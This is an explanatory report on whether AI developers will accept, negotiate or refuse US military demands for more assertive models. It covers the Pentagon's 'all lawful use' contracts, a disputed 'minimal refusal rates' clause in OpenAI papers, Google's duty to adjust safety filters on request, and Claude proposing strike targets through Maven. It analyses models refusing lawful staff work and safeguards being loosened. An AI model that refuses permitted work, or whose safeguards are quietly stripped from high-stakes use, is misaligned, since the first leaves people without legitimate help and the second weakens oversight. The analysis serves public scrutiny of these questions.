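# Whether AI developers will accept, negotiate or refuse military demands for more assertive models

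## What the military is asking for and how a model's behaviour is set

Large language models are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Since the summer of 2025, the United States Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has held contracts for them with four companies that also sell them to the public: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok), now part of SpaceX. All four are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.

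A model sold to the public is built to be quite cautious. It declines some questions, answers others in generalities and adds caveats to many of its judgements. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT, when asked to help rank targets for drone strikes, replied, "I can't provide a prioritization scheme for conducting UAV airstrikes". Most customers will never need such help, but an armed force will. Complaints about this caution are not limited to the present administration. Albergotti's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026) notes that Mieke Eoyang, a deputy assistant secretary of defense under President Biden, told Politico that guardrails made for civilians, especially those that discourage violence, conflict with the Pentagon's task of planning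 for lethal force.

A developer with a defence contract may face a demand for a more assertive model. No published contract uses the word "assertive", which covers at least four changes: fewer refusals, less deflection, less hedging, and more readiness to recommend action. The developer can accept, negotiate or refuse, and its choice depends a good deal on which changes the customer wants.

### One question, answered at four levels

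In an invented case, an analyst on a brigade staff has three reports: an enemy mechanised battalion has left its barracks for a wood twelve kilometres from the border, fuel trucks have followed it, and its radios have gone quiet. The analyst gives the reports to a model and asks whether the battalion intends to attack within 72 hours.

The most cautious reply is a refusal to assess the intentions of military units, on grounds of safety or policy. The analyst learns nothing about the battalion but knows to look elsewhere.

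Deflection is harder to spot than refusal. The model writes four paragraphs on how analysts infer intentions from logistics, posture and communications, but never answers the question about the battalion in the wood. Anyone who counts only refusals will score this as an answer, so a model can have a refusal rate close to zero and still be of no use to the brigade.

A hedged reply does address the battalion. The model writes that the battalion might be preparing to attack, but that the movement also fits an exercise, a rotation or a deception, and no firm conclusion is possible. All of this may be true. If the three reports don't contain enough information to distinguish an attack from an exercise, the model should report that uncertainty, and deleting the caveat makes the answer worse.

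A model can hedge less in two different ways. It could put the chance of an attack at about 30%, point out that nobody has reported bridging equipment or a field hospital, and name the sighting that would raise the estimate. Or it could write that the battalion will attack. Both replies are more assertive than the hedged one, but they differ in calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often a judgement proves right. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance, about three in ten happen. A customer who asks only for "less hedging" has not said which reply it wants.

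Finally, the model could go beyond the estimate the analyst asked for and recommend an action, such as moving the reserve company to the river crossing tonight or striking the fuel trucks. Such a decision depends on matters the three reports do not cover, including how much risk the commander will accept and how the enemy would interpret a sudden movement of reserves. How readily a model recommends action is also largely independent of how confident it is. A 30% estimate can support a firm recommendation to move the company, because moving it would do little harm and being caught unprepared could do a lot, but the same estimate is a poor reason to open fire.

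Officials who draft procurement rules already treat refusals and expressions of uncertainty differently. Early in 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the clause, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but it "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The language on uncertainty follows Executive Order 14319 of July 2025. McCarter & English (2026), a law firm, sets out the order's principles for the models that agencies buy. A vendor that reduced refusals by training its model to sound more certain than the evidence allows would meet the draft's requirement on refusals but breach its requirement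 on uncertainty.

The GSA draft is evidence of how federal drafters think about refusal and doubt, but it is not a Pentagon text and does not show what the armed forces have signed. A June redraft pulled back from the licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### The layers of control

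How the analyst's question comes out depends on decisions at four layers, and different people make them.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and usage policy | Says what the customer may do with the model; alters no reply by itself | The vendor writes the policy; vendor and customer bargain over the contract, which can override it |
| Training | Forms the model's habits: when it refuses, how it words doubt, whether it volunteers advice | The vendor |
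| System instructions | Standing text that the model receives ahead of every user's question | Whoever runs the application: the vendor, a contractor or a military office |
| Runtime filters | Separate programs that check questions and replies and block some of them | The vendor, where the model runs in the vendor's cloud; often the customer, where it runs on the customer's machines |

The contract layer gets the news coverage, but it has the least direct effect on what the analyst reads. A usage policy is a set of written rules for how people may use the model. If the Pentagon strikes out a vendor's rule against targeting, an officer can ask a targeting question without breaching the contract, but the model may still refuse because nobody has changed it.

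Most of a model's caution comes from training. A model learns first from a vast body of text, and its developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad replies. If the raters mark down confident answers about violence, the model becomes cautious about the whole subject, including the parts a brigade staff needs. That caution is spread over billions of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot remove it by deleting a line in a file. Changing it takes another round of training, which can also change the model's answers to questions nobody had in mind. A mission model, a version of a commercial model adapted for national security work, may involve training of this kind. One person familiar with the Pentagon talks said that the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios, or why, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes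 other AI labs into major dilemma*.

System instructions are by far the easiest way to change a model's behaviour, and they take effect from the next question. An operator can write that users are cleared analysts, that the model should give one best estimate with a probability, and that it should recommend a course of action only on request. But instructions can only change behaviour within the limits set by training, and a model strongly trained to refuse a request may keep refusing it regardless of the instructions.

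A filter can only block replies, so switching it off reduces refusals but cannot make a vague reply precise or add a probability that the model never stated. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the GSA draft's rule against refusals would affect filters and other guardrails that work while the model is running. The drafters added that the rule does not require retraining the model or altering its weights. A vendor could therefore remove every such filter and still deliver a model that hedges as much as before.

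Vendors can also loosen one layer and keep control of the rest. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract that permits "all lawful purposes" but leaves the company "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters, classifiers and monitoring that it runs around the model. The models stay in the cloud, where OpenAI can update the classifiers, and engineers with security clearances work alongside the customer. OpenAI also wrote that it would not supply models without safety training, and that other laboratories had reduced the guardrails on their models and relied mainly on usage policies.

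### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) says the awards are for developing "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with limited supervision, across a variety of mission areas. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists OpenAI's agreement at a potential value of $1,999,999, about one per cent of the announced maximum.

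At that stage the vendors' own rules still applied. OpenAI wrote when it announced its award that all uses must be consistent with its usage policies, and the examples it gave were mostly administrative: health care for service members, programme and acquisition data, and cyber defence.

The contract papers put more emphasis on military uses. The news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. They must also brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the department's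 AI strategies, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. The contracts also require "risk forecasting", in which the companies predict the dangers of their own coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the forecasting.

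The passage most relevant to the models' behaviour, shared across the contracts, covers "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas that include intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions and threats and give them test datasets drawn from its own work, and the companies refine their models in response. This process could make the models more assertive, better calibrated or both, but the published wording does not specify how their behaviour should change. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, and the government blacked out their descriptions.

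### From GenAI.mil to the classified networks

Most service members use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. The Pentagon assigns each of its cloud systems an "impact level" based on how sensitive its data is. GenAI.mil is at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is what Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI effort, said at the launch that three million people would start with the portal and then take the models to higher classification levels, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

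By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August after a long wait (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The work is mostly paperwork, though some of it is important. A Pentagon official said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months (Washington Examiner, *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, 2026). The department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for its version of ChatGPT (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

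A model's reluctance matters less on this kind of work. The vendors had relaxed their terms for it anyway, though accounts differ on how far. Axios wrote that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified use. In February 2026, Jeans and Seetharaman wrote for Reuters that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users while some guardrails remained. The Reuters account is more exact, so the Axios report should not be read as meaning that no safeguards remained.

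Military staffs plan missions and choose targets on classified networks. Until 2026 Claude was the only frontier model available on those networks. It was supplied through the software company Palantir and other third parties, and the government was bound by Anthropic's usage policies. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the military paired Claude with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Together they suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to the Washington Examiner, which cited reporting in the Washington Post. So a model from the vendor with the best-known usage limits was already part of a system at the high end of the assertiveness scale, one that proposed what to strike. Limits on use are therefore less closely tied to reticent behaviour than the public dispute suggests.

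On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) for classified networks at Levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the terms as "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not included because its talks with the Pentagon had broken down over two limits on use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models by 10 September. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". Michael was speaking for a buyer that is fighting Anthropic in court, and he gave no figures on refusals or accuracy.

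### The demands of early 2026

The central text is the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. One paragraph, under a heading containing the phrase "hard-nosed realism", includes two demands of different kinds.

One demand is about permitted uses. The department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This all-lawful-purposes clause lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, without the vendor's own restrictions. The memorandum does not pair the clause with any requirement on how often the model may refuse or how it should express doubt.

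The other demand is about behaviour. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts", and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a primary criterion for buying models. Objectivity is clear enough for questions of fact, but much less clear for the battalion in the wood, where nobody can check the answer for 72 hours. A commentary in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* puts the difficulty well: "What does objectivity mean when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities?" A benchmark that rewards calibrated estimates would favour a different kind of model from one that penalises every caveat.

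Other parts of the memorandum concern model behaviour indirectly. A project named Agent Network is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. This is the closest the strategy comes to asking for models that recommend action. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what a model does and what its makers and users intend. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to build and test a separate military version of each. The department will therefore mostly get the commercial model's behaviour, moderated by instructions and looser filters.

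In a speech three days later, Hegseth treated the two demands as one. "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he said, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A model might not "allow" a use because the vendor's contract forbids it or because the model itself refuses, and each problem has a different remedy. A person familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Albergotti that Hegseth had in mind Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was about the uses its contract would permit.

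The February push also involved both usage rules and model behaviour. At a White House event on 10 February, Michael told technology executives that the military wanted their models on classified as well as unclassified networks. Jeans and Seetharaman reported that the Pentagon was seeking this without many of the standard restrictions that the companies apply to users. They described two kinds of restriction, the safeguards that developers build into the models and the guidelines that they ask customers to follow. Pentagon officials objected to both, arguing that compliance with American law should be enough. For the guidelines, this is an argument about authority, and the all-lawful-purposes clause fully meets that objection. The clause does not remove built-in safeguards, because a model can still refuse a lawful request if it was trained to, and only the vendor can change that training.

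There is little public evidence that the Pentagon has asked in writing for more assertive models. The main evidence is a clause on "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract papers, which both parties describe as a rejected draft. The department has not released the May agreements, and Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth in July that Congress knew nothing of their substance beyond lawful operational use. Her letter also asked what testing the department does to compare "the accuracy and soundness of models from different providers" (Warren, 2026).

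## The case for accepting: the Pentagon, Google and xAI

Under Secretary Emil Michael has made most of the public case for accepting. When he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, he read the vendors' contracts and disliked Anthropic's. "There's 25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," he told Pirate Wires (2026). By his account, the terms barred using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes, which is routine work for a military staff. He spent three months negotiating with Anthropic and eventually made the same demand of all four developers. "We have to be able to use any model for all lawful use cases," he said, as quoted in Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’*.

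### Who gets to decide

Michael's case is partly about who has the authority to set defence policy. Congress passes laws on surveillance and weapons, the president signs them, and agencies write the detailed rules. In his view, a company that adds its own restrictions is making defence policy without a mandate from voters. Michael said he would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", and he called the idea "not democratic", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. Officials also raised a practical objection, telling Axios that the military cannot argue with a vendor about individual uses, before or after the event.

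This is a strong argument about how the military uses models. If a lawful strike goes badly wrong, Congress can hold hearings and voters can punish the government, but voters don't elect a vendor's policy staff.

The argument is weaker on whether a model is fit for a task, because the vendor usually knows more about that than the customer. A defence secretary can lawfully decide to use a model for something it does badly. The vendor also cannot simply state a safe limit, as the maker of a metal part might. One source familiar with the talks told Axios that predicting a model's behaviour is harder than working out how much heat a metal will withstand.

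Michael told Breaking Defense that he wanted guardrails, then said, "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications." That request is about how models behave, and it is more moderate than the phrase "all lawful use cases" suggests, though only the vendor can do much of that tuning.

### A safeguard that fails at the wrong moment

Michael's other main worry is reliability. He told a group of venture investors that it would be "extremely dangerous" if an AI agent the military was relying on suddenly stopped because of safeguards the company had built in, and he called this "a risk I cannot take."

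Refusals are more disruptive when they come from agents than from chatbots. When a chatbot declines a question, the user loses a minute and tries something else. An agent that gathers intelligence, drafts half of an operations order and then declines to continue leaves the staff with an unfinished plan and possibly no time to complete it by hand. The disruption is greater when the staff have come to depend on the agent.

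Michael has also used two faster scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping soldiers, and only an automated laser can stop them. In the other, a hypersonic missile leaves 90 seconds to respond. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic offered an exception for each case as he raised it, and that he couldn't run a department that way. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he said. He also said Anthropic had suggested he call whenever he needed another exception, a claim Anthropic has called "patently false".

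These scenarios are not the best evidence for his case. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google researcher said that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. The laser and the interceptor would presumably depend mostly on other software. A language model's refusal is more likely to do harm earlier, in planning and intelligence work, where it would cause a delay of minutes or hours. The halted agent is a more realistic worry, though Michael presented it as a hypothetical too and cited no operation that a vendor's safeguard had stopped.

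His point about exceptions is sound, and it also applies to training, though he does not take it that far. No one can list in advance every lawful thing an army will need to do, so a contract that works by exceptions will always have gaps. Similarly, a developer cannot foresee every lawful request that its model will refuse, and the all-lawful-purposes clause does not change those refusals. A customer who takes the halted agent seriously therefore needs more than a contract that permits every lawful use.

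Michael also fears that a vendor will interfere deliberately. He told Pirate Wires that after the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic had implied that it might withdraw its software or add a guardrail to prevent an operation. Anthropic denies this. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner". No published record shows which account is right. Whether or not Michael's fear was justified, it explains much about the contracts that followed.

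### Rivals abroad and at home

Hegseth's January strategy rests on competition. "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future," the Department of War memorandum reads. Michael likewise argues that China could give its own drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy whatever American companies decide. He wants a partner who will still be there when the technology matures, and said "I need someone who's not going to wig out in the middle" on a podcast in March, SecurityWeek reported.

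Google has moved towards this view. In 2018, after a staff revolt, it chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. That year it also published principles that ruled out weapons work. In February 2025 it removed that exclusion, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's laboratory Google DeepMind, maintains that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a researcher who has since left, quotes this on his blog, turntrout, and points out that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the removal.

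Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave the company's fullest defence in a memo to staff after the classified deal became public. He argued that continued national security work with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*). He also wrote, "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Miller says the memo did not directly confirm that the contract existed.

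The commercial version of the argument is that the work will go ahead even if a company declines it. Palantir took over Maven when Google left, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme. By April 2026 Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already signed.

This is true but partly self-fulfilling, because each company that signs makes it easier for the Pentagon to do without the next one that refuses. In February, when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks, defense officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. One source acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. The race with China is a reason to get capable models into service quickly, but a model with fewer refusals or caveats isn't necessarily more capable.

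### Google's classified agreement, clause by clause

Google amended its $200 million contract on 27 April 2026 to put Gemini on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Hundreds of its employees had asked the company that day to refuse classified work.

The news site The Information reported the terms, citing one person familiar with the matter. The Jerusalem Post carried the details, but Reuters could not verify the report. A source separately confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios for *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Google has confirmed that it amended the contract, but it has never confirmed specific terms, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

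The broadest clause lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", so the law replaces Google's usage policy as the outer limit. According to Defense One (2026), the standard wording in Hegseth's strategy means that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a special, higher one. The clause widens what an analyst may ask Gemini but doesn't change how Gemini answers.

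A second clause covers the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about. The parties agree that Google does not intend its system for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, which covers choosing targets, and that it "should not be used for" such purposes "without appropriate human oversight and control". Legal experts told Nolan that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

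The qualification at the end matters as much as the weak verb. Read literally, it could apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the wording would allow mass surveillance with a suitable official in charge. It also leaves room for a model that proposes targets, provided a person reviews them, so it does little to discourage the most consequential kind of assertive behaviour, recommending what to strike. The word "appropriate" also appears in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted by Senator Warren (2026), which already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so on weapons Google seems to have accepted something close to the Pentagon's existing rule.

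The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This clause addresses Michael's fear that a vendor will step in during an operation. It restrains the company's managers and lawyers but has no effect on a refusal that Google trained into the model months earlier.

The remaining clause deals at least partly with such refusals. It requires Google to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks. This is the clearest demand about model behaviour that any frontier developer is known to have accepted. The other three clauses govern what people may do or decide, while this one can change the text the analyst sees. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that, as he reads it, Google has to remove a technical safeguard if it stops the government from doing something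 lawful. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

It is unclear how far the duty extends, because the press has quoted the other clauses but only paraphrased this one. "Settings and filters" most naturally means the runtime filters, and perhaps the thresholds at which they act. It doesn't seem to cover retraining. A Google spokesperson said that giving the Pentagon access to Google's models stops short of developing custom ones, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

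If that reading is right, Google has agreed to fewer refusals but to little else on the list of assertive behaviours. With the filters off, Gemini would still answer the analyst as it was trained to. Google would also be loosening its safeguards without seeing the results because, according to The Next Web, it cannot see the questions or answers on networks cut off from the public internet.

Among the contract papers released to The Intercept, an OpenAI amendment of 27 February has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section. The absence may mean very little, because The Intercept is still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified work, where an oversight section would be most likely to appear.

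### xAI and the agreements of May 2026

xAI accepted sooner and said less about it. By 19 February a senior administration official was telling Axios that one laboratory was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. Four days later a defense official confirmed that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not respond to requests for comment on either occasion.

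xAI's reasons therefore mostly have to be inferred. Its founder, Elon Musk, has attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety, so he probably had little objection in principle to the Pentagon's demand. No reporting has described limits on surveillance or weapons in xAI's agreement, not even advisory ones like Google's. There is also no public account of whether xAI must adjust its filters or has changed Grok for the classified networks. xAI is the clearest case of a company accepting the military's terms of use, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a company would accept demands about how its models behave.

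On 1 May the Pentagon extended the approach to eight companies, announcing seven in the morning and adding Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Only three of them, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI and Google, are among the four frontier developers that won contracts in 2025, so the eight signatures are weaker evidence of an industry consensus than they appear. Most of the other five are better known for chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote to Hegseth in July.

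The official announcement gives "lawful operational use" as the shared standard but does not show whether all eight companies accepted the same terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether they had, how the terms differed from xAI's February agreement, and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon did not offer to Anthropic.

The department's stated aim was to avoid "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told CNBC that "overreliance on one vendor is never a good thing", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Using several suppliers is ordinary good practice in procurement, but it also weakens each vendor's bargaining position, because an office that finds one model too reticent can switch to another. GenAI.mil already offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. If users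 drift towards the model that refuses least, the Pentagon may get more assertive models without writing the demand into any contract.

### The contest that Google left

Google accepts military work, but there are limits to what it will build. Early in 2026 it entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Software would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into digital instructions for the swarm. Google's entry was among the successful ones. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government it was withdrawing, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

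Records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Officially, Google cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to concentrate on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review. The review may have been the deciding factor or one of several. Later stages of the contest were to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which go far beyond turning the word "left" into a command.

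Google signed the classified agreement eleven weeks after that withdrawal. The Next Web describes the distinction between the two decisions as one between selling access to a general model and building a specific weapon. It doubts that this distinction means much on a classified network, where the customer can use the general model for any lawful purpose. That criticism is fair if the concern is how the military will use Gemini, but the distinction matters more for how the model behaves. General access gives the Pentagon the commercial model with looser filters, whereas in a bespoke project Google's engineers would shape a system for a military task.

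A request to retrain Gemini to commit to judgements more readily would fall between the two, and Google's record does not show clearly how it would respond. Its 2025 contract already provides for "iterative refinement" of its models for uses including intelligence analysis. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The drone contest suggests that such a review can end in a refusal.

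Other developers set different limits on their participation. xAI stayed in the contest. OpenAI agreed to translate voice commands but stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection, Axios reported. Anthropic also applied, even as it was refusing the all-lawful-purposes clause, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). It judged that its proposal did not cross its own red lines, but the Pentagon did not select the proposal. A company's position on contract language therefore does not reliably predict which projects it will join.

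### What already binds the user

Critics of Google's deal object that wording such as "should not be used for" limits nothing. Michael answers that law and department policy already set the limits. He told Breaking Defense that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the department has regulated autonomy for years. According to Defense One, he also said that the AI ethics principles the Pentagon adopted during the first Trump administration still apply, and that people in a hierarchical department follow such directives. On this view, a vendor's restriction is redundant if the law already covers the case, and it is illegitimate for vendors to impose limits beyond the law.

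Even if Google's contract is weak, the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act still limit what the Pentagon can do. But the law has gaps. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, and Warren notes that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

The department's own rules fill some of those gaps, but it can change them. Hegseth's strategy requires officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, and creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. There is no public sign that the board has acted on the directive on autonomous weapons, but the department can revise that directive without the consent of vendors that rely on it.

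Human oversight is hard to reconcile with Michael's own examples. He says no person could react to a hypersonic missile in 90 seconds, so a person cannot be the safeguard there. He instead justifies autonomy in that case by saying the risk is low, because the interceptor would be shooting at a missile in space. He says the department is working out how much autonomy to allow at each level of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to write a "five-second rule" into law. In a paper that Axios quotes, the group argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp.

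In slower work, such as judging what the battalion in the wood intends, an officer has time to review the model's answer, but how useful that review is depends partly on what the answer contains. The officer can check an estimate that lists the missing evidence more easily than a flat prediction of an attack. Neither surveillance law nor the weapons directive governs which of the two a model should give, so a developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms because the law already binds the user still has to decide how confident its model should sound.

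## The case for negotiating: OpenAI and the "minimal refusal rates" clause

OpenAI accepted the military's main term and negotiated over the rest. In February 2026 it agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but it says it kept control of the technical safeguards around them. It also says it rejected a clause under which its models would seldom refuse requests. That clause is the closest publicly known example of a written demand for a more assertive model, and the government has given conflicting accounts of it.

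### The clause in P00003

The wording appears in contract papers that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. One of them, P00003, is an expanded version of the prototype contract that OpenAI won in July 2025. Its deliverables include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines a mission model as one that OpenAI builds for national security work and that has "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on 6 February 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003. Together, the two papers look like a signed contract for a model that rarely refuses.

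The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received is marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked for confirmation, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon replied that P00003 was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

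Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in Michael's office, then told The Intercept that the document might be a draft, though he was not sure what it was or why officials had released it. "There might be some stray voltage or wires crossing," he said. He promised a full explanation but stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said that P00003 "was not the final version" and that the "correct document" would follow, without giving a date. The Intercept had not received that document when it published the story in September.

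OpenAI's denial was firmer. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that P00003 appeared to be an early draft from the department. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it," he said. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

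### What is established and what is disputed

The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates" is well established. OpenAI's denial depends on that request, because Evans attributes the wording to the department. No Pentagon official quoted by The Intercept contradicted him.

The dispute is over whether OpenAI ever agreed. The 6 February paper is the best evidence that it did. But that paper is compatible with OpenAI's account if the label P00003 covered both a draft with the definition, which officials released by mistake, and a final version without it, which the parties signed. The lawyer's first answer is only modest evidence against this explanation, because a lawyer who received the wrong file might have confirmed it in good faith. Releasing the signed text would settle the question.

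Bliss's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. It covers only active contracts and one exact phrase, so it would still be true if an earlier signed contract had contained the phrase and a later one had replaced it, or if the current contract required the same thing in different words. The later agreement, dated 27 February, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. OpenAI therefore probably still has to do some work on mission models for the Pentagon, but the public cannot see how the contract now defines those models.

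Even as drafted, the clause is vague. The released text does not indicate whether the rate is a share of all requests, all lawful requests or a fixed set of test questions, and it sets no threshold. The clause also covers only refusals, so a model could satisfy it by deflecting requests instead of refusing them.

Still, the clause goes further than Google's duty to help adjust its filters, because it describes the models themselves.

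### The classified agreement

OpenAI negotiated its classified agreement in about three days. Michael's talks with Anthropic were failing when he called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Wednesday 25 February. The two sides had a rough framework within a day, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, which cites the New York Times. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman had meanwhile told staff in a memo that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

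*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman described the terms to staff on the Friday afternoon, a few hours before he announced the deal. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to make a model do a task it had refused. This is almost the reverse of the clause in P00003. If Altman was right, the Pentagon had moved from asking for minimal refusals to tolerating whatever refusals OpenAI built in. But his assurance comes from a source at the meeting and a summary of the meeting, and it does not appear in the contract text that OpenAI has published.

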